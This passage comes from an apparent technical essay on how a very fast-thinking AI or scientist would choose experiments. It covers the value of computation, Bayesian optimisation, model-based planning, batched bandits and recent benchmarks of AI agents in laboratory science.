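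Faster thinking doesn't remove the need for rules of thumb about what to compute. In one simple problem that Hay and colleagues solve, the most computations an optimal agent would ever do grows roughly in proportion to 1/*c*, where *c* is the utility lost per computation, while the time needed to calculate the optimal policy grows with 1/*c*². If *c* falls tenfold, the agent can justify about ten times as many computations, but planning them optimally takes about a hundred times as long. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the general difficulty as a regress, in which choosing computations optimally requires even more demanding reasoning one level up. Even a very fast mind would have to end that regress with a rule of thumb at some level.

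### What cheap thought changes

The simplest change is that the agent can compare more experiments. At *s* = 1,000, the 200 hours of valuation take 12 minutes. The agent could value every candidate, then vary each one's dose, timing and measurements and value those versions too.

A fast-thinking mind could also design experiments that separate many hypotheses at once. Suppose exactly one of 16 equally likely explanations is true and each experiment takes a week. A scientist who tests one explanation at a time needs 8.4 weeks on average and may need 15. If the mind can find experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, it needs four weeks. Experiments with four distinguishable results, each matching a quarter of the remaining explanations, would reduce that to two weeks. Designing such experiments may take a lot of thought, since the mind has to work out what every explanation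 predicts for every design it considers.

Statisticians call this approach Bayesian experimental design, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by Lindley. The approach often ranks experiments by how much uncertainty they are expected to remove. This suits someone who wants to know which explanation is true, but it can mislead someone who has to choose an action. For example, the 65 per cent test removes some uncertainty about the product but is worthless to the company.

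Finally, a fast mind could plan several experiments ahead. Suppose the company can run two of the 65 per cent tests, and their errors are independent. Neither test is worth anything alone, but two negative results would be enough to stop the launch, which makes the pair worth 6.2. If the company orders the second test only after a negative first result, it buys 1.47 tests on average, so the plan pays if each test costs less than 4.2.

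An agent that considers only the value of the next test would never start testing. Hay and colleagues found the same tendency in agents that plan their thinking one computation at a time, which stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a family of algorithms that do a lot of computation to choose each trial. Engineers and scientists use it to find the best settings for something that is slow or expensive to test. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials science problem as having 5 to 15 variables, such as temperature and composition. Each experiment can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, so researchers test less than 0.1 per cent of the possible designs.

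Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the standard procedure:

1. Run a few trials spread across the range of possible settings.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at every untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Score the untested settings with a formula called an acquisition function, and run the trial with the highest score.
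4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero improvement. Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70 per cent. The model predicts 72 per cent for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 68 per cent for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 8. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 2.3 for B. The algorithm chooses B, although B's predicted yield is below the current best, because B has a fair chance of doing much better.

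An alternative called the knowledge gradient scores a trial by how much it would raise the model's best prediction across all settings, including those the trial didn't test. A trial can therefore be valuable even if its own result is poor. To estimate this score, a computer simulates a result, updates the model, finds the new best setting and repeats the process many times. With the parameter values Frazier suggests, it simulates about a million results to choose one real trial.

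Researchers usually limit the number of trials and ignore the computing needed to choose them. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) defends this by arguing that, when each trial takes a lot of time or money, "it is easy to justify some extra computation to make better decisions". The same reasoning would apply to almost every physical experiment a fast mind runs.

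### How far ahead to look

Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient are one-step rules, which choose each trial as if it were the last. An ideal algorithm would consider every sequence of trials, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. With 100 candidate trials and ten possible results for each, every extra step multiplies the number of branches by 1,000. The table shows how long it would take to assess every branch at one second of human-speed thought each.

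| Trials planned ahead | Branches | At human speed | At *s* = 1,000 | At *s* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 1 million | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 billion | 32 years | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years | 32 years | 11.6 days |

A thousandfold increase in speed lets a mind plan one more trial ahead. During a week-long cell culture, a mind at *s* = 1,000 could plan two trials ahead by this method, and a mind at *s* = 1,000,000 could plan three. Good approximations would let either plan further ahead, but Frazier warns that the errors and extra computation of approximate planning often outweigh its benefits.

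Planning several steps ahead may also gain little over one-step rules. Researchers have found the optimal multi-step policy for a few special problems, and in one group of these the knowledge gradient performed within 98 per cent of it. According to Frazier, one-step rules may be nearly optimal in general, or planning ahead may matter in practical problems that nobody has identified yet.

Newer experiments haven't settled the question. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares the rules on the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many false peaks and a best possible score of 0. After 100 rounds on the five-variable version, expected improvement reached −16.6, its two-step version −16.9, and the one-step knowledge gradient −5.6. In this test, the method of valuing a trial mattered much more than the number of steps planned ahead. But *How Many Initial Points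 Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that two-step planning helps on a small three-dimensional grid, where it made the results depend much less on how many trials were run before the algorithm began choosing them.

The resources each trial uses matter too. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that train many versions of a machine learning model in short bursts and incur a penalty for each burst. The paper's one-step rule stops training when no single burst is expected to improve the result by more than its penalty. According to the statistical model, this rule tended to stop too early when penalties were small but lost little when they were large. On recorded training runs from three benchmarks, a two-step correction improved the results in two of the three when penalties were small.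 When penalties were large, the one-step rule was usually about as good.

The pair of 65 per cent tests behaves in the same way. At a price of 1 per test, the company loses 4.7 by looking only one test ahead. At a price of 5, the best plan is to launch without testing, and the one-step rule leads to the same choice. For this kind of decision, looking further ahead therefore helps most when each trial costs little. It may help a fast mind less, because each of its trials takes a long time. Vu and colleagues also found that the one-step rule did better with models that used each result to learn about other candidates. A fast mind might gain more by improving its model than by planning a fourth or fifth trial.

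### When the model is wrong

All these calculations depend on the agent's model of the world. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that an experimenter relies on the model both to design the experiment and to interpret the result. So an error in the model can lead the experimenter to run the wrong test and then misread the result.

Suppose the company believes its test is 90 per cent accurate when it is only 60 per cent accurate. It launches after a positive result and holds back after a negative one, as before. Its true expected value is now 23.2, less than the 28 from launching without a test. More calculation would not correct the mistake if it used the same wrong accuracy figure.

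When thousands of experiments are compared, some will have estimates that are too high by chance, and the top-ranked experiment is especially likely to be one of them.

A missing hypothesis is harder to deal with than a wrong number. If the true explanation isn't among the 16, the four-week plan will still pick one of them. Four yes-or-no experiments have 16 possible patterns of results, and the plan matches each pattern to one explanation, so no result can reveal that the list is incomplete. A fifth experiment might, but the model gives it a value of zero because it already assigns the chosen explanation a probability of 1. The slower scientist, who tests each explanation separately, would need 16 weeks to test them all, but 16 negative results would show that the list was incomplete.

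Fast thought can reduce these risks. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* proposes choosing the experiment that does best if the model is wrong in the most damaging way. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) finds that robust designs resemble the conditions in which people will use the results, and avoid magnifying the model's errors. A fast mind could check a design against thousands of rival models before running it. But it could not check the design against an explanation it had never thought of, so it would have reason to reserve some trials for tests that its own model predicts will be uninformative.

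### Whether AI agents choose well

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether AI agents can choose the next experiment in a real laboratory. Its 20 tasks come from unpublished records of drug discovery and genomics work. Each agent received the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and had to commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

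Five agents attempted each task once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The other three met between 18 and 30 per cent. The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47 per cent of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21 per cent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

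In one task, one of four cell-killing compounds strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling pathway, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the cells' deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues advised GPT-6 Astra to put first "the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", its score on the task rose from 20 to 75 per cent. Given similar one-sentence hints, GPT-6 Astra also got four other decisions right that every agent had previously got wrong.

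Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models already have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints only partly support this, because knowing which consideration matters is much of the skill of choosing an experiment. A weakness of the grading is that it rewards agreement with one laboratory, whose decision may not have been the best, and no agent met 182 of the 406 criteria. The researchers work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce similar tasks for partners. Still, ranking the right test second is a clear failure to value information and would delay a real laboratory by weeks.

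In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested a simpler version of the choice between gathering information and acting. An agent sees three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. It can guess a box at any time or open one to check, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and γ is 0.6, guessing at once is worth 0.70 and checking first is worth 0.54. If γ is 0.8, checking first is better, at 0.75.

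Ding and colleagues gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared its actions with those of a policy they had worked out mathematically.

| | Share of problems in which the model followed the policy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No probabilities, no step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities given, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
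| Probabilities given, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

The policy itself earned 0.649. The probabilities helped only when combined with reasoning, and reasoning helped little without them. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since no agent could choose optimally in this game without knowing the probabilities. But the result shows that even a small model can judge whether a check is worth making when it has the right probabilities.

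In more realistic tasks, where those numbers had to be estimated, the gains were smaller. In one task, the model could look up the answer to a factual question, but doing so reduced its reward. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, used past questions to correct its overconfidence, and told it the corrected figure. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

In another task, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test its assumptions about the format first or simply run its code and see whether it worked. After ordinary training by trial and error, the model always ran a test first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. When Ding and colleagues gave the model estimated probabilities for each format, it began to adapt its choice to the penalties, and its reward after training rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The benefit shrank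 as the estimates got worse.

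## Replacing physical trials with simulation and prediction

An agent that can predict an experiment's result accurately enough doesn't need to run the experiment. A mind with years of subjective time between results can build a model from the data it already has, try thousands of actions in the model, and carry out only the most promising one.

### Dyna and learned models

The clearest version of this method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), the DeepMind researchers van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides define planning as any extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data. They define a model as a function that takes a situation and an action and returns the reward and the next situation.

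Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1990, combines planning with real experience:

1. The agent picks an action in its current situation.
2. It carries out the action in the real environment and records the reward and the new situation.
3. It uses the record to correct its model.
4. It uses the same record to update its values, which are estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring.
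5. It picks a situation and an action, predicts the outcome with the model, and updates its values as if that outcome had really happened.
6. It repeats step 5 a set number of times, then returns to step 1.

Suppose a robot has to take ten steps along a corridor to reach a reward, and each update adjusts the value of one step using the value of the next. On the first trip, only the last step gains any value, because each earlier step was updated from a step that had no value yet. Each further trip carries the value back by one step, so the first step gains value only on the tenth trip. With Dyna, the robot can make the same updates in its model after a single trip. If it picks steps at random, it needs about 90 simulated updates on average to replace the other nine trips.

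An agent can also plan without a model by storing its experiences and learning from them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a perfect model, used only in situations the agent has already observed, would return exactly what the stored record contains. An imperfect model used in the same way should therefore do no better than replay. Results on Atari video games supported their argument. In a like-for-like comparison, an agent that relied on replay scored higher, with less experience and less computation, than another group's agent, which planned using a neural network trained to predict the games' screens.

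A model has an advantage over stored records when the agent faces a situation the records don't contain, because the agent can use the model to predict several possible futures from there. In a small maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent search its learned model before each move, and deeper searches helped it more. Errors in the model also do less harm when the agent uses it only to choose actions. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks there, finds a wall and corrects the model. The correction requires one real trial, which is quick in a maze but takes a week in a cell culture.

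### How much thought an observation can support

The replay ratio is the number of learning updates a system makes for each real interaction with its environment, so it measures how much computation goes into learning from each observation. If a robot's computer became a thousand times faster, the robot could raise its replay ratio a thousandfold without moving more often.

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) tested several ratios using soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, to make a one-legged robot hop. The robot was simulated, but the algorithm could learn about it only by acting. The table shows the average score over ten runs.

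| Replay ratio | Score after 300,000 interactions | Score after 500,000 interactions | Approximate updates by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 107 | 191 | 0.5 million |
| 4 | 171 | 255 | 2 million |
| 8 | 80 | 294 | 4 million |
| 32 | 121 | 162 | 16 million |

After 500,000 interactions, more computation had improved the score up to a ratio of 8. At a ratio of 4, the algorithm scored almost as high after 300,000 interactions as it did after 500,000 at a ratio of 1. At 32, it did four times as much computation as at 8 and scored 45 per cent lower. The scores after 300,000 interactions follow no clear order, so ten runs on one task don't establish the best ratio precisely.

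On other tasks, the extra updates could hurt performance at much lower ratios. Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 improved the standard algorithm's score, averaged over runs of a million interactions, on two tasks and lowered it on two others. The score fell by more than a third on one of the latter two, which involved a running four-legged robot.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which a network fits old experiences too closely, and to a gradual loss of its ability to learn from new ones. Nobody knows the underlying cause of this loss. Affected networks often have inactive neurons and unusually large connection weights, but researchers have found counterexamples to every proposed sign of the loss.

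One remedy is to wipe the network periodically and retrain it on the stored experiences, although the agent performs badly just after each reset. AltNet avoids this drop by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the stored experiences of both, and at fixed intervals the system wipes the acting network and swaps their roles. At a ratio of 4, AltNet scored 386 on the hopping task after 500,000 interactions, 31 per cent above the standard algorithm's best result. Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 improved AltNet's average score on all four tasks.

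The drop at a ratio of 32 is therefore probably due more to a fault in the standard algorithm than to there being nothing left to learn. The comparison can't prove this, because each agent collects its own data and a better agent may reach more informative situations. Still, a fast mind that learned in the standard way could gain nothing from thinking longer about each observation, and might get worse.

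### What a fixed set of data can't reveal

Even a learner without such faults would eventually get everything it could from a fixed set of data. Information theory expresses this limit as the data processing inequality. If *X* is a fact about the world, *D* is the data and *C* is any conclusion that a mind computes from *D* alone, then

*I*(*X*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

Here *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. Thinking can preserve the information in the data or lose some of it, but can't add to it.

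If a drug works in 7 of 10 patients, the standard error of its estimated success rate is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 patients it would be about 1.4 points, and no analysis of the first ten patients alone can provide that precision. A mind might narrow the estimate using what it knows about similar drugs, but that knowledge came from other observations.

Some methods extract everything relevant from the data almost immediately. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of a least-squares method that predicts future reward with a linear formula. One pass through the data gives the best fit, so further planning adds nothing.

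Most data has not been analyzed so thoroughly. Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse by doing a great deal of calculation on measurements that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had made years earlier. A fast mind could expect to make more such discoveries from existing data, though nobody knows how many.

### Small errors in long plans

A learned model makes mistakes, and in a long simulation each prediction starts from the one before. The table shows the chance that the whole simulation is right, assuming that every step has the same chance of being right and that one wrong step makes the rest wrong.

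| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To simulate a plan ten times as long with the same reliability, the agent needs a model with about a tenth of the error rate. Running the same model faster does not lower its error rate. The table underestimates reliability for systems that correct themselves. For example, if a model slightly misjudges an incubator's temperature, the thermostat may cancel the error.

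Randomness causes a different problem for models that predict only the average outcome. If a ball is equally likely to roll to the left or right of a post, its average position is inside the post, and the simulation then continues from a position the ball can't occupy.

Model errors can also damage what the agent has already learned. A Dyna agent updates its value estimate for one situation using its estimate for the next. If the model keeps predicting situations that never occur in reality, real experience never corrects the estimates for those situations. Van Hasselt and colleagues show mathematically that the errors can then feed back into one another and make the estimates grow without limit.

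Planning backwards can reduce the harm from model errors. The agent starts from a real situation, uses the model to guess what came before it, and updates the value of that imagined situation. If the guess is wrong, the agent has probably changed the value of a situation it will never meet. In a four-room maze, agents that planned backwards learned faster at first than agents that planned forwards. Without randomness, forward planning later caught up, and backward planning ended slightly worse than replaying stored experience. When a fifth of moves went in a random direction, forward planning never reached the best policy.

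The usual remedy for a poor model is to correct its predictions often. A robot that checks its position ten times a second can use a crude model, since each prediction only has to hold for a tenth of a second. A mind that gets its next observation in a week must predict the whole week. It may also choose a bad plan because the model overestimates that plan's value.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the strongest case that humans use evidence poorly. It is a short story followed by an argument. In the story, people are much smarter on average than today. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim in sequence, and people discover that the changes encode a picture. More pictures arrive after long gaps. They come from slow-thinking beings in another universe who are running the human world as a simulation. Humans work out the physics of that universe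 from a few pictures and later use that knowledge to act there. The humans are in the same position as a fast AI whose makers seem almost motionless to it.

Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Counting bits makes the claim more plausible than it first sounds. A yes-or-no observation can rule out half of a set of equally likely explanations, so 1,000 ideal observations could identify one theory among 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A small black-and-white webcam image contains about 2.5 million bits, while the basic equations of general relativity fit on one line. But few of the image's bits are nearly as informative as an ideal observation, because most describe lighting, grass or the apple's skin.

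Several theories may also fit the same images, a problem called underdetermination. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, during which an apple falls about two centimetres from rest. If the reasoner can measure each position to within a millimetre, it can estimate the acceleration to within about 20 per cent. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. The reasoner therefore can't use the images to distinguish the two theories, or to rule out a law under which apples fall differently on certain days of the week. It could dismiss such a law as needlessly complicated, but that judgment would come from its prior assumptions.

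This limits what the reasoner could safely do with relativity, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that the reasoner would consider the theory. Having the right theory among the candidates is useful mainly because it helps the reasoner choose what to observe next. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gave, so astronomers could compare the two predictions at a single eclipse in 1919.

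This kind of reasoning suits physics unusually well because physical laws are so compact. By contrast, the human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits uncompressed, and much of the sequence results from historical accidents. A mind might deduce all of chemistry from a few images and still not know which proteins a particular bacterium makes. The story is therefore a better guide to discovering general laws than to curing a disease.

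Chaos can prevent prediction even when the laws are known exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e*, the largest tolerable error is *E* and errors double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

*d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one. The forecast is then usable for about 20 days. Measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more precisely would add only another 20 days, and thinking a thousand times faster would add none. An agent can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on the forecast, just as engineers design a bridge for any likely weather.

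The last obstacle is computational hardness: an answer may follow from the data but take too long to calculate. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If computing time grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more particles.

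Exact calculation is often unnecessary. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without simulating every atom as the protein folds, so the difficulty of exact calculation is a weak argument against useful prediction in general. But AlphaFold learned to make these predictions from laboratory data, which a mind that had seen only a few images would lack.

### Predictions tested in the laboratory

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Google researchers Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system's predictions by growing semiconductors. The system, Co-Scientist, runs on Google's Gemini models. It adapted existing recipes to the equipment in one laboratory. The recipes were for sheets, one molecular layer thick, of molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, and all three materials grew at the first attempt.

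The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the system cut recipe development from days to minutes. People still had to load the samples by hand, and the crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes. Schmidgall doesn't know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. Three successes in three attempts is also a small sample, since even a true success rate of 37 per cent would produce three in a row about one time in twenty.

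Optimised recipes for these semiconductors already existed, so the model could draw on a lot of earlier work. Schmidgall and colleagues also wanted a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material that usually requires toxic etching. This less familiar task took much longer. According to TechFeed, Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback to produce a similar layered structure, and the team has not yet confirmed how its atoms are arranged.

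Co-Scientist predicted from a few images how colonies of engineered *E. coli* would spread at different doses of a chemical. The predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

A prediction about a material can be correct without showing whether the material can be made. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether AI models can find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. Seven models each averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run, as judged by quantum-mechanical calculations, but only one material from the whole test had a plausible method of production.

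In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on its models' designs could bind to five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of small proteins meant to attach to each target. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

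The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19 per cent, although results from separate experiments are only roughly comparable. GPT-6 models did better when they started with molecules that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. In a similar test on therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

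Computer predictions narrowed an enormous number of possible small proteins to 322 for laboratory testing. About one in nine of these bound to its target, and the other 287 showed no binding. Binding is only an early step towards a drug. Researchers would still have to test whether the proteins are specific, stable, biologically active and safe, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

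The success rate varied greatly between targets. According to oaoage, 18 of the 35 successful designs bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one bound to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, a laboratory would need to test about 7 designs to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds to IL-17A, and about 150 for TrkA.

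## Running many trials at once

Testing 150 protein designs against TrkA one at a time, at a week each, could take almost three years. Even if the laboratory stopped at its first success, it would run about 58 tests on average, which would take more than a year. Testing all 150 together would take a week but require about 92 more tests on average.

A round, or batch, is a set of trials that start together and whose results the agent reads before choosing the next set. When feedback is slow, a few large rounds are better than many small ones because each round requires only one wait, however many trials it contains. For a mind at *s* = 1,000, 58 weeks of single tests last about 1,100 subjective years, while a one-week round lasts about 19. Fast thought also makes large rounds more practical, since the agent has to design every trial and interpret every result.

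The drawback of running trials in parallel is that the agent must choose every trial in a round before seeing any of that round's results, as Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*.

### The cost of not learning along the way

Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a cell culture. There are 1,024 possible doses, the highest certainly works, and testing one dose takes a week. With one trial at a time, the biologist can test the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, which takes ten trials, or ten weeks. To finish in one week, the biologist has to test all 1,023 doses below the highest at the same time.

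| Rounds (one week each) | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

With two rounds, the biologist first tests 31 evenly spaced doses, then the 31 doses in the gap that contains the answer. Going from one week to two saves 961 trials, whereas going from five weeks to ten saves only five trials. Three rounds are cheapest if a week's delay costs as much as ten trials, but one round is cheapest if it costs as much as 1,000.

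Some questions take no more trials to answer when the trials run at the same time than when they run one after another. The mind that had to identify one of 16 explanations with four yes-or-no experiments could give each explanation a four-digit binary number and design each experiment to reveal one digit. No experiment's design would depend on another's result, so all four could run in the same week.

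The trials in a round also have to complement one another. An algorithm that scores each trial separately might fill a round with near-copies of the highest-scoring one, although a second copy adds much less useful information once the first is under way. One remedy is to update the model as if the first trial had already returned its predicted result, and then choose the second.

### Bandits and regret

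The dose problem is tidy because every result is certain. For noisy results, mathematicians use the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. Its regret is the reward it can expect to lose by not choosing the best option every time. After *T* trials,

regret = *T* × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

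Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average rewards of the options the agent chose. If one drug cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent, giving the worse drug to 200 people produces a regret of 20 cures.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analysed what happens when the agent sees results only at the end of each of *M* rounds. Their policy works by elimination:

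1. Test every remaining option equally often.
2. At the end of the round, drop any option whose average is too far below the leader's for chance to be a likely explanation.
3. Repeat with a larger round.
4. In the last round, use only the leader.

In the worst case, the policy's regret grows in proportion to

*T*^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of √*K* for *K* options. Gao and colleagues also proved that no other policy with *M* rounds can do much better. The table gives the values for a million trials, ignoring all these factors.

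| Rounds | Exponent | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.571 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.533 | about 1,600 |
| 6 | 0.508 | about 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 (feedback after every trial) | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The figure for two rounds comes from balancing two possible losses. Suppose there are two options and the first round has *n* of the *T* = 1,000,000 trials. If one option is much worse, the first round loses about *n* units of reward, ignoring constants. If the options are nearly equal, *n* trials can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about 1/√*n*. The agent may then use the wrong option for the remaining trials, losing about *T*/√*n* units. The two losses are equal when *n* is *T*^(2/3), or 10,000.

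With three rounds, the first can be cut to about 2,700 trials because the second will detect smaller differences. Any option that survives the first round is probably at most about 0.02 units worse than the best, so the agent can use another 136,000 trials to compare the survivors and lose only about 2,700 more units. It then uses the remaining 861,000 trials on the winner.

Each extra round roughly halves the distance between the exponent and one half, so the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to log log *T*. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) studies the case where similar options, such as neighbouring temperatures, give similar results. In that setting, ⌈log₂ log₂ *T*⌉ + 1 rounds are enough for nearly the best possible regret, or six rounds for a million trials and seven for a trillion. At a week per trial, a million trials would take 19,000 years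 in sequence but six weeks in six parallel rounds.

Gao and colleagues proved that choosing each round's size after studying the previous results, rather than in advance, barely improves the worst case. Ma and colleagues found the same for related options. So a fast mind's extra thought between rounds has to help mainly through the choice of what to test.

### A harder standard

The results so far concern the worst case, in which the difference between the options is whatever size produces the most regret. A more demanding standard is to match the regret of an agent with constant feedback when the best option is better than the others by a fixed amount. That agent soon identifies the best option, and its regret then grows only in proportion to log *T*.

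Regret is much higher with only a few rounds. For *T* trials in *M* rounds, the upper bound that Esfandiari and colleagues prove for their elimination policy is larger than the sequential regret by a factor of about *T*^(1/*M*). For a million trials, the factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 10 with six and 2 with 20. At a week per round, 20 rounds would take 20 weeks, compared with a million weeks to run the trials one at a time. About log *T* rounds are therefore enough to keep regret within a constant factor of what is possible with feedback after every trial, and Gao and colleagues proved that the number required is at least of order log *T* / log log *T*.

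Regret is the right measure for a clinical trial, where every patient given the worse drug matters. Researchers looking for a good recipe in a laboratory may not care how many bad ones they try. The theory of regret is still useful to them because, as Ma and colleagues note, the best achievable error in a final choice is no larger than the best achievable average regret per trial.

### When large rounds don't work

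Steps can't be run at the same time when each needs the product of the one before. A chemist can't run the fifth reaction of a synthesis until the fourth has produced its material. In other cases the steps are independent but each trial is expensive. The single-round dose search needs 1,023 cultures instead of 10. That many trials may be acceptable with cells in a plate, but not with rocket engines.

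When equipment is scarce, a large round of trials has to be run as several smaller ones. If a laboratory has 50 incubator places, a round of 1,000 week-long cultures takes 20 weeks. The laboratory might as well read each week's results before it fills the incubator again.

Trials can also interfere with one another. If researchers vaccinate half the people in a village, the other half also become less likely to catch the disease, so the vaccine looks less effective than it is.

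Finally, the theory assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, an agent may spend a whole round on an option that has stopped working. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that regret in this setting is at least of order *T*/*M*. Ignoring constants, an agent with ten options and a million trials would need roughly 300 rounds to match the best regret possible with feedback after every trial.

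### GPT-5 and a robot laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a robot laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents rather than in living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients that affect one another. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield by its brightness.

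GPT-5 wrote recipes for plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies, and control samples. A program checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually incubated the plates for 20 hours, and returned the measurements. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments.

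| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began with no results or example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra chemicals, following GPT-5's suggestions |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet and computer access, a rival laboratory's paper, fuller data, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
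| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Ranking of designs by a rubric that human experts wrote |

Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over the six rounds, slightly more than the sum of the individual figures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, which matches Smith and colleagues' total for the whole six-month project.

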